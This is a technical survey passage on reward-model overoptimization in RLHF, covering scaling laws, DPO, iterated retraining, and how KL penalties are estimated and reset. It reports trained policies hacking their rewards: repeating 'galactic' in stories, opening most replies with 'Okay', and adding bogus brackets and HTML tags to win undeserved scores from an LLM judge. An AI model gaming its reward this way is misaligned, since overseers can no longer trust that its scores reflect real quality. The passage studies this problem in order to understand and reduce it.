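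Statisticians call this covariate shift under misspecification. The inputs change while the relation between inputs and correct labels stays the same. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the idea to RLHF. Write $\mathcal{L}_\pi(\phi)$ for the reward model's expected loss on pairs of responses from policy $\pi$. Let $\phi^\circ$ be the weights that minimise this loss for the supervised policy, and $\phi^*$ the weights that minimise it for the current policy $\pi$. Then, by definition,

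$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\phi^\circ) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\phi^*).$$

As the number of comparisons of the supervised policy's responses grows, the fitted reward model approaches $\phi^\circ$, but training the current policy requires $\phi^*$. This mismatch causes an error in the policy gradient. Ackermann's team concludes that standard RLHF may fail to find the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and unlimited reinforcement learning.

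The inequality doesn't determine the size of the gap, which can be zero if the reward model is flexible enough to represent human preferences exactly. The gap may therefore be small for large neural networks, which are very flexible. Finite datasets cause a similar problem even for a flexible reward model, because it learns little about responses that the supervised policy almost never produces.

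### Early reward models changed during training

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of RLHF and kept updating its reward predictor as the agent trained. In its experiments on Atari games and simulated robots, three processes ran in parallel: the agent acted, people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its recent behavior, and the reward predictor trained on all the comparisons collected so far. The reward for a given behavior could therefore change from one hour to the next.

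The team noted that this learned reward might be non-stationary, so they chose policy-gradient methods, which they expected to work better with a changing reward. For the robots they used trust region policy optimization, a forerunner of PPO that also limits the size of each update. They adjusted only one of its settings, a bonus for varied actions, because small updates can lead to too little exploration when the reward is changing.

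Christiano's team also tested collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. To make such tests affordable, they generated the labels from each task's true reward instead of asking people. In the game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Early clips of an unskilled player presumably contained many lost points and few winning shots, so the predictor had little chance to learn to reward scoring. The team concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

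RLHF designers therefore have to choose between two kinds of non-stationarity. Updating the reward model changes the policy's objective during training, while freezing it keeps the objective fixed but lets the reward model's error grow as the policy changes. InstructGPT mostly took the second approach. Freezing is less risky for a language model than for a Pong player because the language model's policy needs to change less.

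### How far a policy can move before quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the damage done by training a policy against a frozen reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so the OpenAI team used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO with no KL penalty.

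The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. Gao's team also tried *best-of-n sampling*, which draws $n$ responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that these formulas fit the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

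The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the gains erode. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the gold reward peaks at a distance of $\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. For best-of-$n$, halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance to the peak and the gold reward there.

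Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could move further before quality fell. In the reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every proxy size. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, improved less with training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

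The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 6, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, a divergence of about 10. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

A gap between proxy and gold reward does not by itself prove that the reward model has become less accurate. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then also selects for lucky noise, and the expected gain in quality is only a fraction of the gain in score:

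$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, only half of the apparent improvement is real, even when the reward model is equally noisy everywhere. Noise of this kind slows the rise in quality but can't make it fall.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses moving outside the reward model's training data. Their example is a reward model that learns that longer answers are better, which is true in its training data but not beyond some length. This is a plausible reading of the curves, though they did not measure the reward model's accuracy as the policy moved. Ackermann and colleagues measured it in a toy problem where each action was a point on a plane. The reward model ranked pairs from the initial policy well, then quickly lost accuracy as the policy moved, and the true reward fell after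 an initial rise.

Overoptimization still affects much newer models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to write stories, using a reward model fitted to human preferences. The reward model's score kept rising, but the policy's score on a separate writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by the end of training. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In a second experiment, on counselling conversations, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

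Distribution shift only partly explains habits like these. A perfectly accurate judge of single replies might not object to one that starts with "Okay", because nothing is wrong with that reply on its own. The problem is that most of the replies start that way, and a reward that scores one reply at a time was unable to measure this from the start.

### Overoptimization without reinforcement learning

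In best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold reward rises and then falls as $n$ increases, even though the policy's weights never change. There is no feedback loop between the policy and its training data, no value network to lag behind, and no need to divide credit between tokens. This suggests that the feedback loop is not the main cause of overoptimization.

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same proxy score, so the two curves look very different when plotted against divergence. They are much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but peaks at a higher gold reward, so it does not look clearly worse in this comparison. Drifting data, stale value estimates and poor credit assignment may all damage particular runs, but overoptimization can happen without any of them.

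Best-of-$n$ does not remove distribution shift, however. All $n$ candidates come from the original model, but the winner is an unusual one. The distribution of winners has a KL divergence of

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

from the original distribution, or about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. The shift comes from selection instead of from training.

Best-of-$n$ sampling can make a type of response at most $n$ times more common than it was under the original model, because a type with probability $p$ appears among the $n$ candidates with probability at most $np$. If one response in a million exploits a flaw in the reward model, best-of-1,000 will choose such a response at most 0.1% of the time. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so once the policy has produced the exploit, repeated updates can make it appear in almost every response.

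DPO is an even stricter test because it uses a fixed set of human comparisons, and nothing the policy writes enters its training data. It minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right).$$

This is the reward model's loss from the standard pipeline, with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. The experiments used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of $\beta$, and GPT-4 judged the summaries.

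With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy. With a weak constraint on that movement, performance often peaked after only a quarter of the data, so repeated examples can't explain these early declines. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence and about the same error as a quadratic in $d$. The 1-billion-parameter models started to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

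Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with a simple example. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. One labeler preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and nobody saw C. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% minimize the loss, but so do 1%, 1% and 98%, so the policy can put nearly all its probability on the response nobody judged. In a slightly larger toy problem, with a single comparison between two sequences of actions, all three methods moved probability onto sequences outside the data.

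These results show that overoptimization can occur without non-stationary training. It only requires that people have compared a tiny share of the possible responses and that optimization favors responses outside that share. In RLHF, the policy's movement during training is one way this happens, and an especially powerful one because the movement has no built-in limit. A KL penalty restrains it.

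### Reweighting old comparisons

If the reward model's errors come from this movement, retraining it for the policy's current responses should help. The cheapest approach reuses the old human comparisons but gives more weight to those between responses the current policy is likely to write. Ackermann and colleagues weight each comparison by

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

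where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the supervised policy that wrote the responses. With enough data, minimising the weighted loss gives the best reward model for the current policy. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so the formula is always defined. But if the dataset contains no responses of 300 words, no weighting can show how people judge them.

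In the two-dimensional toy problem, the method worked as the theory predicts. After two rounds of retraining, the policy came close to the best possible reward, while ordinary PPO stalled.

The team then tried it on language models, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They trained the policy with PPO on 100,000 samples at a time and retrained the reward model between stages. On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained in three stages beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO with the same total of 300,000 samples, averaged over three random seeds. The win rate for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. On a chatbot task, the gains were smaller, about three percentage points for each model.

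Besides retraining the reward model at each stage, the team also reset the value network and the optimizer, and replaced the reference policy in the KL penalty with the latest policy. They tested these changes separately on the Pythia model, with one random seed.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with value network and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with a new KL reference | 67.5% |
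| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference added 7.9 points without changing the reward model. The full method added 9.0 points with two stages and 12.1 with three, so most of the improvement came from the new reference. Ordinary PPO's results had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across seeds, so the two-stage version's 1.1-point advantage over moving the reference could be due to chance. Resetting the value network made almost no difference, which suggests that a degraded critic was not limiting this run.

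The settings also removed almost all of the correction, so the retrained reward model learned from almost evenly weighted data. Importance weights for whole responses can be very large, so the team used a mixture of the two policies in the denominator and then raised the weights to the power of 0.001. The mixture caps each weight at 10, and $10^{0.001}$ is about 1.002. A pair $e^{100}$ times less likely under the new policy than under the old one still gets a weight of about 0.9. Other settings gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no clear trend as the weighting became stronger. All of them beat the 64.4% for PPO in that comparison.

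If an outdated reward model were the main problem, retraining more often should have helped, but it led to a worse final policy. Ackermann's team says this is likely because the value network needs time to recover after each reset. That makes the result hard to interpret, but it doesn't support the reward-model explanation. The language-model experiments are good evidence for training in stages with a moving reference policy, but much weaker evidence for correcting the reward model by reweighting.

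### Collecting new comparisons

New human comparisons provide information that reweighting can't. In the response-length example, a straight line fitted to responses of 200 to 400 words slopes downwards, so it correctly favors shorter ones. But it gives an empty response a score of 8.7, although its true quality is zero. A policy that moved a long way between updates could swing between very short and very long responses. With small steps and frequent updates, the policy would settle near 200 words, because the reward model only needs to be accurate for nearby responses.

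Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of repeating the whole process. If a policy covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the total gold reward is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

The last term is the gain from repetition. The second round adds $0.69\beta d$, the third $0.41\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\beta d$, so the gains shrink quickly. The estimate assumes that distances add up across rounds and that a new reward model starts with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which the team did not test.

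Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy wrote new pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model on the labelled pairs and used it to train a policy for 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxies had 70 million or 160 million.

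One experiment tested three ways to use preference comparisons from different rounds: keep only the newest, sample a fixed number from all rounds, or pool everything. The policy restarted from the supervised model in every round. After one round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those divergences with all three methods.

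The newest-only version is the best evidence in this section that the policy's movement matters. Its reward model trained on no more comparisons than the first-round model, but a later policy had written the responses, and these fresh comparisons prevented the collapse.

Pooling worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The improvement can't be due only to fresher data, because the pooled dataset was up to four times as large and Gao's team had already found that more data reduces overoptimization. Pooling also covers the full range of policies from the supervised model to the latest one, which is useful if training restarts from the beginning each time.

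Restarting was important because when Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it often could not recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a new reward model. Its responses had become too uniform for further training to change much. Interpolating between the weights of the old and new policies worked better, but the worst runs still did not recover. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

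AI companies have used this approach for years. Wolf's team reports that Anthropic's researchers used iterated RLHF in 2022 because their reward models were unreliable at high scores, where they had little data. The researchers restarted from the supervised model in each round. According to Ackermann's team, Meta's Llama 3 (2024) went through several rounds of rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) still describes periodic retraining on the active policy's responses as the state of the art.

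Gauthier's team also warns that retraining the reward model on the policy's responses can backfire, because the policy then affects its own future reward. Ordinary policy-gradient updates ignore this effect. The team shows mathematically that a policy optimizing for the long run would maximize the current reward plus a correction for how each response changes the next reward model. They argue that without this correction, the policy can exploit an error in the reward model and then produce data that reinforces the error.

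In a simulation with a small reward model trained on only the 50 most recent samples, the policy first moved towards the best solution and then drifted away. This was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and larger reward models did much better. The result is consistent with the straight-line example, in which refitting the line makes it more accurate in one region and less accurate in another. It also suggests why pooled data and a more flexible reward model might work well together.

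The evidence from language models is more limited. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, answers from the version with the correction won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties, but that version used the gold judge to calculate the correction. A version that did not use the judge won 55%, and 374 of its 817 comparisons were ties. Gauthier and colleagues did not compare iterated training with a frozen reward model, so the experiment shows that their correction can help but does not show that retraining is harmful.

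Sword Health's more recent experiment tested whether training a reward model on known exploits improves it. Baldo and colleagues had a list of bad habits from an earlier run of their counselling model. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each with a high-scoring response that showed none of these habits and a response to the same prompt that showed at least one. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and about 30,000 original ones.

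The new policy still overoptimized, mostly by finding different exploits. The reward model's accuracy on the test set hardly changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, so the usual test did not show how either model would fail. Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call the wider problem "objective mismatch". Developers train a reward model to agree with a fixed set of preferences, then use it for a different purpose. However, no person judged the new pairs in Baldo's experiment, and the old reward model helped choose the preferred responses, so some of its errors may have carried over. This makes the experiment a weaker test than a new round of human comparisons.

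The same team had more success by changing the reward during training. Every five steps, a second language model read a sample of recent responses, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward, and wrote penalties for them. A third model checked every response against the current list. The final creative writing score was 60.5, compared with 54.8 for the reward model alone, and the final counselling score was 3.80, compared with 3.37. The penalties changed as the policy changed, but they also relied on two more models' judgement of bad habits, so some of the benefit may come from a better reward and not just a more up-to-date one.

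## What the KL penalty does and where it stops helping

The KL penalty can keep the policy among responses that the reward model scores fairly accurately, but it can't make the reward model itself more accurate.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, RLHF maximises the average of $r(y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$ over the policy's responses. The best possible policy has an exact formula:

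$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is the best, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)) + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective leaves

$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z.$$

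The second term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that take many steps.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards of 0 and 2, and the reference policy produces the better one 10% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the better response gets a weight of $0.1 \cdot e^2 \approx 0.74$ and the worse one keeps its weight of 0.9, so the better one's probability rises to $0.74/1.64$, or about 0.45.

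| $\beta$ | Probability of the better response | Average reward | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | almost 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

Only the differences between rewards affect $\pi^*$, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies the numerator and $Z$ by the same factor, which cancels. Doubling every reward has the same effect on $\pi^*$ as halving $\beta$. A $\beta$ of 0.1 can therefore be a strong penalty with one reward model and a weak one with another.

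The penalty on a given response changes as the policy moves, but $\pi^*$ stays fixed as long as the reward model, the reference policy and $\beta$ do. Once the policy reaches $\pi^*$, every response has the same reward after the penalty is subtracted. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the better response gets $2 - 1.51 = 0.49$ and the worse one gets $0 + 0.49 = 0.49$, so training favors neither response.

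Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. If $r$ is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and $\beta = 1$, then $\pi^*$ is the reference policy's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A smaller $\beta$ gives the same evidence more weight.

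Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or splits it among several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward, so the penalty also preserves variety. They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, because it degenerates without the KL term while other ways of matching a target distribution work well. Later runs with verifiable rewards have succeeded without the penalty, which weakens that argument, although those runs may stop before they collapse.

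The formula also shows that the penalty does little against a rare but high-scoring exploit. Suppose the reference policy writes the exploit once in a million responses and all other responses get equal scores. The best policy will write the exploit half the time if the exploit scores $\beta \log(10^6)$, or about $13.8\beta$, more than the others. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is 1.4 points. Making the exploit a thousand times rarer raises the required advantage only to 2.1 points. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the related point that the penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

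### Distance from the reference and the size of each update

In RLHF training, a KL penalty to a fixed reference is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. People often confuse this with the purpose of PPO's clipping, which is to keep each update small enough for the latest batch of samples to remain a good guide.

Limiting the size of each update does not reliably keep the policy close to the reference. If a token's probability grows by 20% per batch, every update is modest, but the probability goes from 1% to 38% in twenty batches. A KL penalty against a fixed reference discourages this cumulative drift, but it does not stop a large jump between two policies that are equally close to the reference.

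PPO limits how far the policy can move from a recent version of itself. Gao and colleagues note that this also made their policy move away from its starting point much more slowly. This indirect effect seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

### Estimating the penalty from samples

There are too many possible responses to compute the KL divergence exactly, so developers estimate it token by token from the policy's own samples, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

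Write $\rho$ for the reference policy's probability of a sampled token divided by the current policy's. The two common estimators are

$$k_1 = -\log \rho, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log \rho.$$

If a token's probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.4, then all the other tokens, treated as a single alternative, have fallen from 0.9 to 0.6. In this case $k_1$ is 1.39 for the token and −0.41 for the alternative, while $k_3$ is 0.64 and 0.09. Both estimators average 0.31, the true KL divergence, but $k_3$ is never negative and varies much less between samples.

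An estimator with the right average can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the weights changes both the value of the estimate for a given token and how often the policy samples that token, so the correct gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[k] = \mathbb{E}\big[k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta k\big]$$

InstructGPT's training subtracted the KL estimate from the reward, which supplies only the first part of the gradient. GRPO popularised adding the estimate to the loss, which the software differentiates directly, and this supplies only the second part. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, warned that putting the estimate in the loss is generally incorrect and reported that several open-source projects did so.

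Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, derived the gradient for each combination and then tested them all. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems with verifiable rewards, using four values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. The gradients below are for the two-token example, where one weight controls the choice, and the last column gives the team's experimental results.

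| Estimator | Placement | Gradient (correct value 0.43) | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Reward | 0.43 | Stable |
| $k_1$ | Loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| $k_3$ | Reward | 0.13 | Collapsed, partly or completely |
| $k_3$ | Loss | 0.30 | Stable |

When $k_1$ is in the reward, the policy gradient leaves out the term that comes from differentiating $k_1$ itself. That term averages to zero, for the same reason that a baseline's contribution does, so omitting it doesn't change the expected gradient. If $k_1$ is in the loss instead, that term is the only one left, so the penalty adds noise without pulling the policy back toward the reference model.

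Shah and colleagues suggest that high bias and variance caused the collapse with $k_3$ in the reward. The bias can push a token's probability in the wrong direction. For example, if the probability has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1, the token's $k_3$ is 1.61, and subtracting that from the reward makes the token even rarer, whereas the correct penalty would make it more common again.

Putting $k_3$ in the loss, as GRPO does, gives the gradient of a different divergence at each token, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \| \pi_\theta)$. This still pulls the policy towards the reference, which may explain why training was stable. But putting $k_1$ in the reward gave better results. At $\beta = 0.05$, the average relative improvement was 6% on maths tests and 19% on college science questions for the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for Llama. Using either estimator in both the reward and the loss restores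 the correct gradient, and those versions also beat $k_3$ in the loss alone.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, disagree with this recommendation for long chains of reasoning because of how it assigns credit. The correct gradient for the whole response penalises each token for the divergence of every token after it, so the first token of a 5,000-token response gets a penalty made of 5,000 noisy terms. They recommend computing the penalty separately at each token and putting it in the loss, with estimators they designed to give correct gradients when used this way. This ignores how a token affects which later states the policy reaches, so it optimises a slightly different objective. Both recommendations may be right in their own settings, since Shah's maths runs capped responses at 1,024 tokens.

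### Changing β or the reference during training

Because the right $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, some developers choose a target KL divergence and adjust $\beta$ during training, raising $\beta$ when the policy is too far from the reference and lowering $\beta$ when the policy is too close. Ziegler and colleagues used this method in 2019 in an early application of RLHF to language models. In the two-response example, a target of 0.41 gives $\beta = 1$ for rewards of 0 and 2, and $\beta = 10$ for rewards of 0 and 20. A drawback is that $\pi^*$ changes whenever $\beta$ does.

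A fixed reference becomes a problem in long runs. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which studies prolonged training on mostly checkable tasks, reports that the KL term came to dominate the loss and policy updates shrank. The remedy was a *reference reset*, which replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimizer.

If each round of training reached its optimum, $n$ rounds at a given $\beta$ would lead to

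$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{n\,r(y)/\beta},$$

the same policy as a single round with a penalty of $\beta/n$. In the two-response example, the better response reaches 0.45 after one round at $\beta = 1$, 0.86 after two and 0.98 after three. Repeated resets therefore remove the limit on how far the policy can go from where it started.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using a smaller $\beta$ works as well as resetting the reference. The task was Reddit summarization, as in the earlier ablation where moving the reference brought most of the gain. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resets gave a higher gold reward than any fixed $\beta$. The win rate against the reference summaries was 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference. Resets also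 helped a larger Pythia model and a small Qwen model, but not a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 82.0% with them and 82.5% without.

The paper's explanation is that long training between resets leads the policy to flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly alter the reward. The reward model's error on the current policy's responses did fall in these periods. However, the proof linking flatness to accuracy assumes continuous actions, which language models don't have. On a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for one model size and worse for the other two.

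Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that doesn't involve reward errors. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, they prove that the policy gradient can make the best response much rarer even as the average reward rises. To see how this starts, suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy produces them 10%, 70% and 20% of the time. If each response has its own weight, the gradient on that weight is the response's probability times its advantage, or 0.027, 0.119 and −0.146. The second-best response gains faster because the policy produces it more often. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the average reward has risen from 0.73 to 0.76, but the best response has fallen from 10% to 9.7%.

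In the worst case, the probability of the best response becomes so small that recovery takes exponentially many steps, even with exact gradients. A KL penalty to the original model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-perfect policy is also weak enough to let that probability collapse. With resets, each round can use a strong penalty and take a small, safe step. Huang and colleagues prove that this avoids the exponential delay for a simplified class of policies. The theory assumes that the reward is correct, so it supports resets as a way to make optimisation easier, not as protection against a faulty reward model.

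Zhang and Ba make the reference a running average of the policy's past weights, so it moves continuously. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the gap between the policy and this average settles at a constant size while both keep moving. The penalty then limits how fast the policy moves rather than how far it gets from its starting point, which makes its effect more like that of clipping. Together with their new KL estimator, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a set of olympiad maths problems from 50.8% with GRPO to 53.9%.

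### When reward errors are extreme

A KL penalty can also fail when the reward model's errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that some policies then have an enormous proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, yet are no better than the reference.

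To build one, take all the responses with errors above $t$ and raise their total probability to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average proxy reward. The KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log \frac{c/t}{P(\text{error} > t)}.$$

Suppose $c = 10$ and errors above $t$ have probability $t^{-3}$. With $t = 1{,}000$, the policy writes responses with errors above $t$ 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. With $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, the divergence is about 0.0003. In both cases the proxy reward rises by at least about 10, and nearly all the responses are the same as before.

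If the tail is exponential, with probability $e^{-t}$, the KL divergence is close to 10 in both cases, because more extreme errors are so rare that the divergence needed to make them common enough cancels the benefit of their size. The closed-form optimum also fails once the reward's tail is heavier than exponential, since $Z$ is then infinite for every $\beta$ and no best policy exists.

Current reward models don't seem to be like this. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it can't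 rule out rare extreme scores.

The heavy-tail argument is therefore more a warning about future rewards than an explanation of the overoptimization Gao's team measured. Kwa's team also proves that light-tailed errors don't cause this harm if they are independent of true quality. They suspect that the errors in Gao's reward models were not independent, and that responses with large errors tended to be worse. A bounded reward, such as pass or fail, avoids the heavy-tail problem, though it can still be wrong.

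### Whether the penalty does more than early stopping

Anyone who can measure true quality during training could drop the penalty and stop when quality peaks. Gao and colleagues found that this would have lost nothing in their setup. When they varied $\beta$, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, and a stronger penalty just made the gold reward level off sooner. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. They warned that the result might be sensitive to their other settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise concludes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence.

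In the AlpacaFarm experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, however, adding a KL penalty raised win rates even though every run used early stopping. They trained Qwen models against reward models fitted to GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences. With the penalty, the win rate rose from 12.8% to 16.9% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, from 21.7% to 27.6% for the 1.5-billion model, and from 44.2% to 52.8% for the 3-billion model. The runs with a penalty had an advantage because the team tuned $\beta$, and the unpenalised runs had no such setting. But the gains appeared at all three sizes, so early stopping probably doesn't do everything the penalty does.

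The same paper reports better results from penalizing the size of the policy gradient instead of the distance from the reference. That method reached 59.2% with the largest model.

### Why some recipes drop the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), a widely cited recipe for training reasoning models on verifiable rewards, omits the KL term. It argues that RLHF adjusts a model's behavior without moving it far from where it started, whereas learning to write long chains of reasoning requires a large change. When answers are checked, the model also has no learned score to exploit. The teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for such tasks too.

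Ackermann's team tested how much the source of the reward matters. They trained Qwen models on school maths problems, with answers scored either by a rule or by a small language model that was given the correct answer. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
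| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The penalty was useless or harmful when the reward came from a rule, but when it came from a judge, models improved greatly with the penalty and were ruined without it. Policies trained without the penalty learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. This is strong evidence that the penalty's main purpose is to limit the damage from a faulty reward, which is a separate problem from unstable learning.

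The penalty can still stabilize training when the reward is reliable. Shah's team found that it prevented instability when the samples came from a policy several updates old, though training without it worked best in a code-reasoning experiment with fresh samples. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), maths training collapsed at high learning rates. A KL penalty did not consistently prevent the collapse, but replaying earlier data did.

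Developers whose rewards are only partly reliable tend to keep the penalty. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), which extends verifiable rewards to subjects where a learned model must check answers, uses $\beta = 0.01$ to reduce the effect of that model's bias. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trains agents to operate graphical interfaces by comparing each action with a recorded demonstration, even though other actions might work equally well. It keeps a KL penalty so that agreement with the demonstrations still predicts task completion reasonably well.

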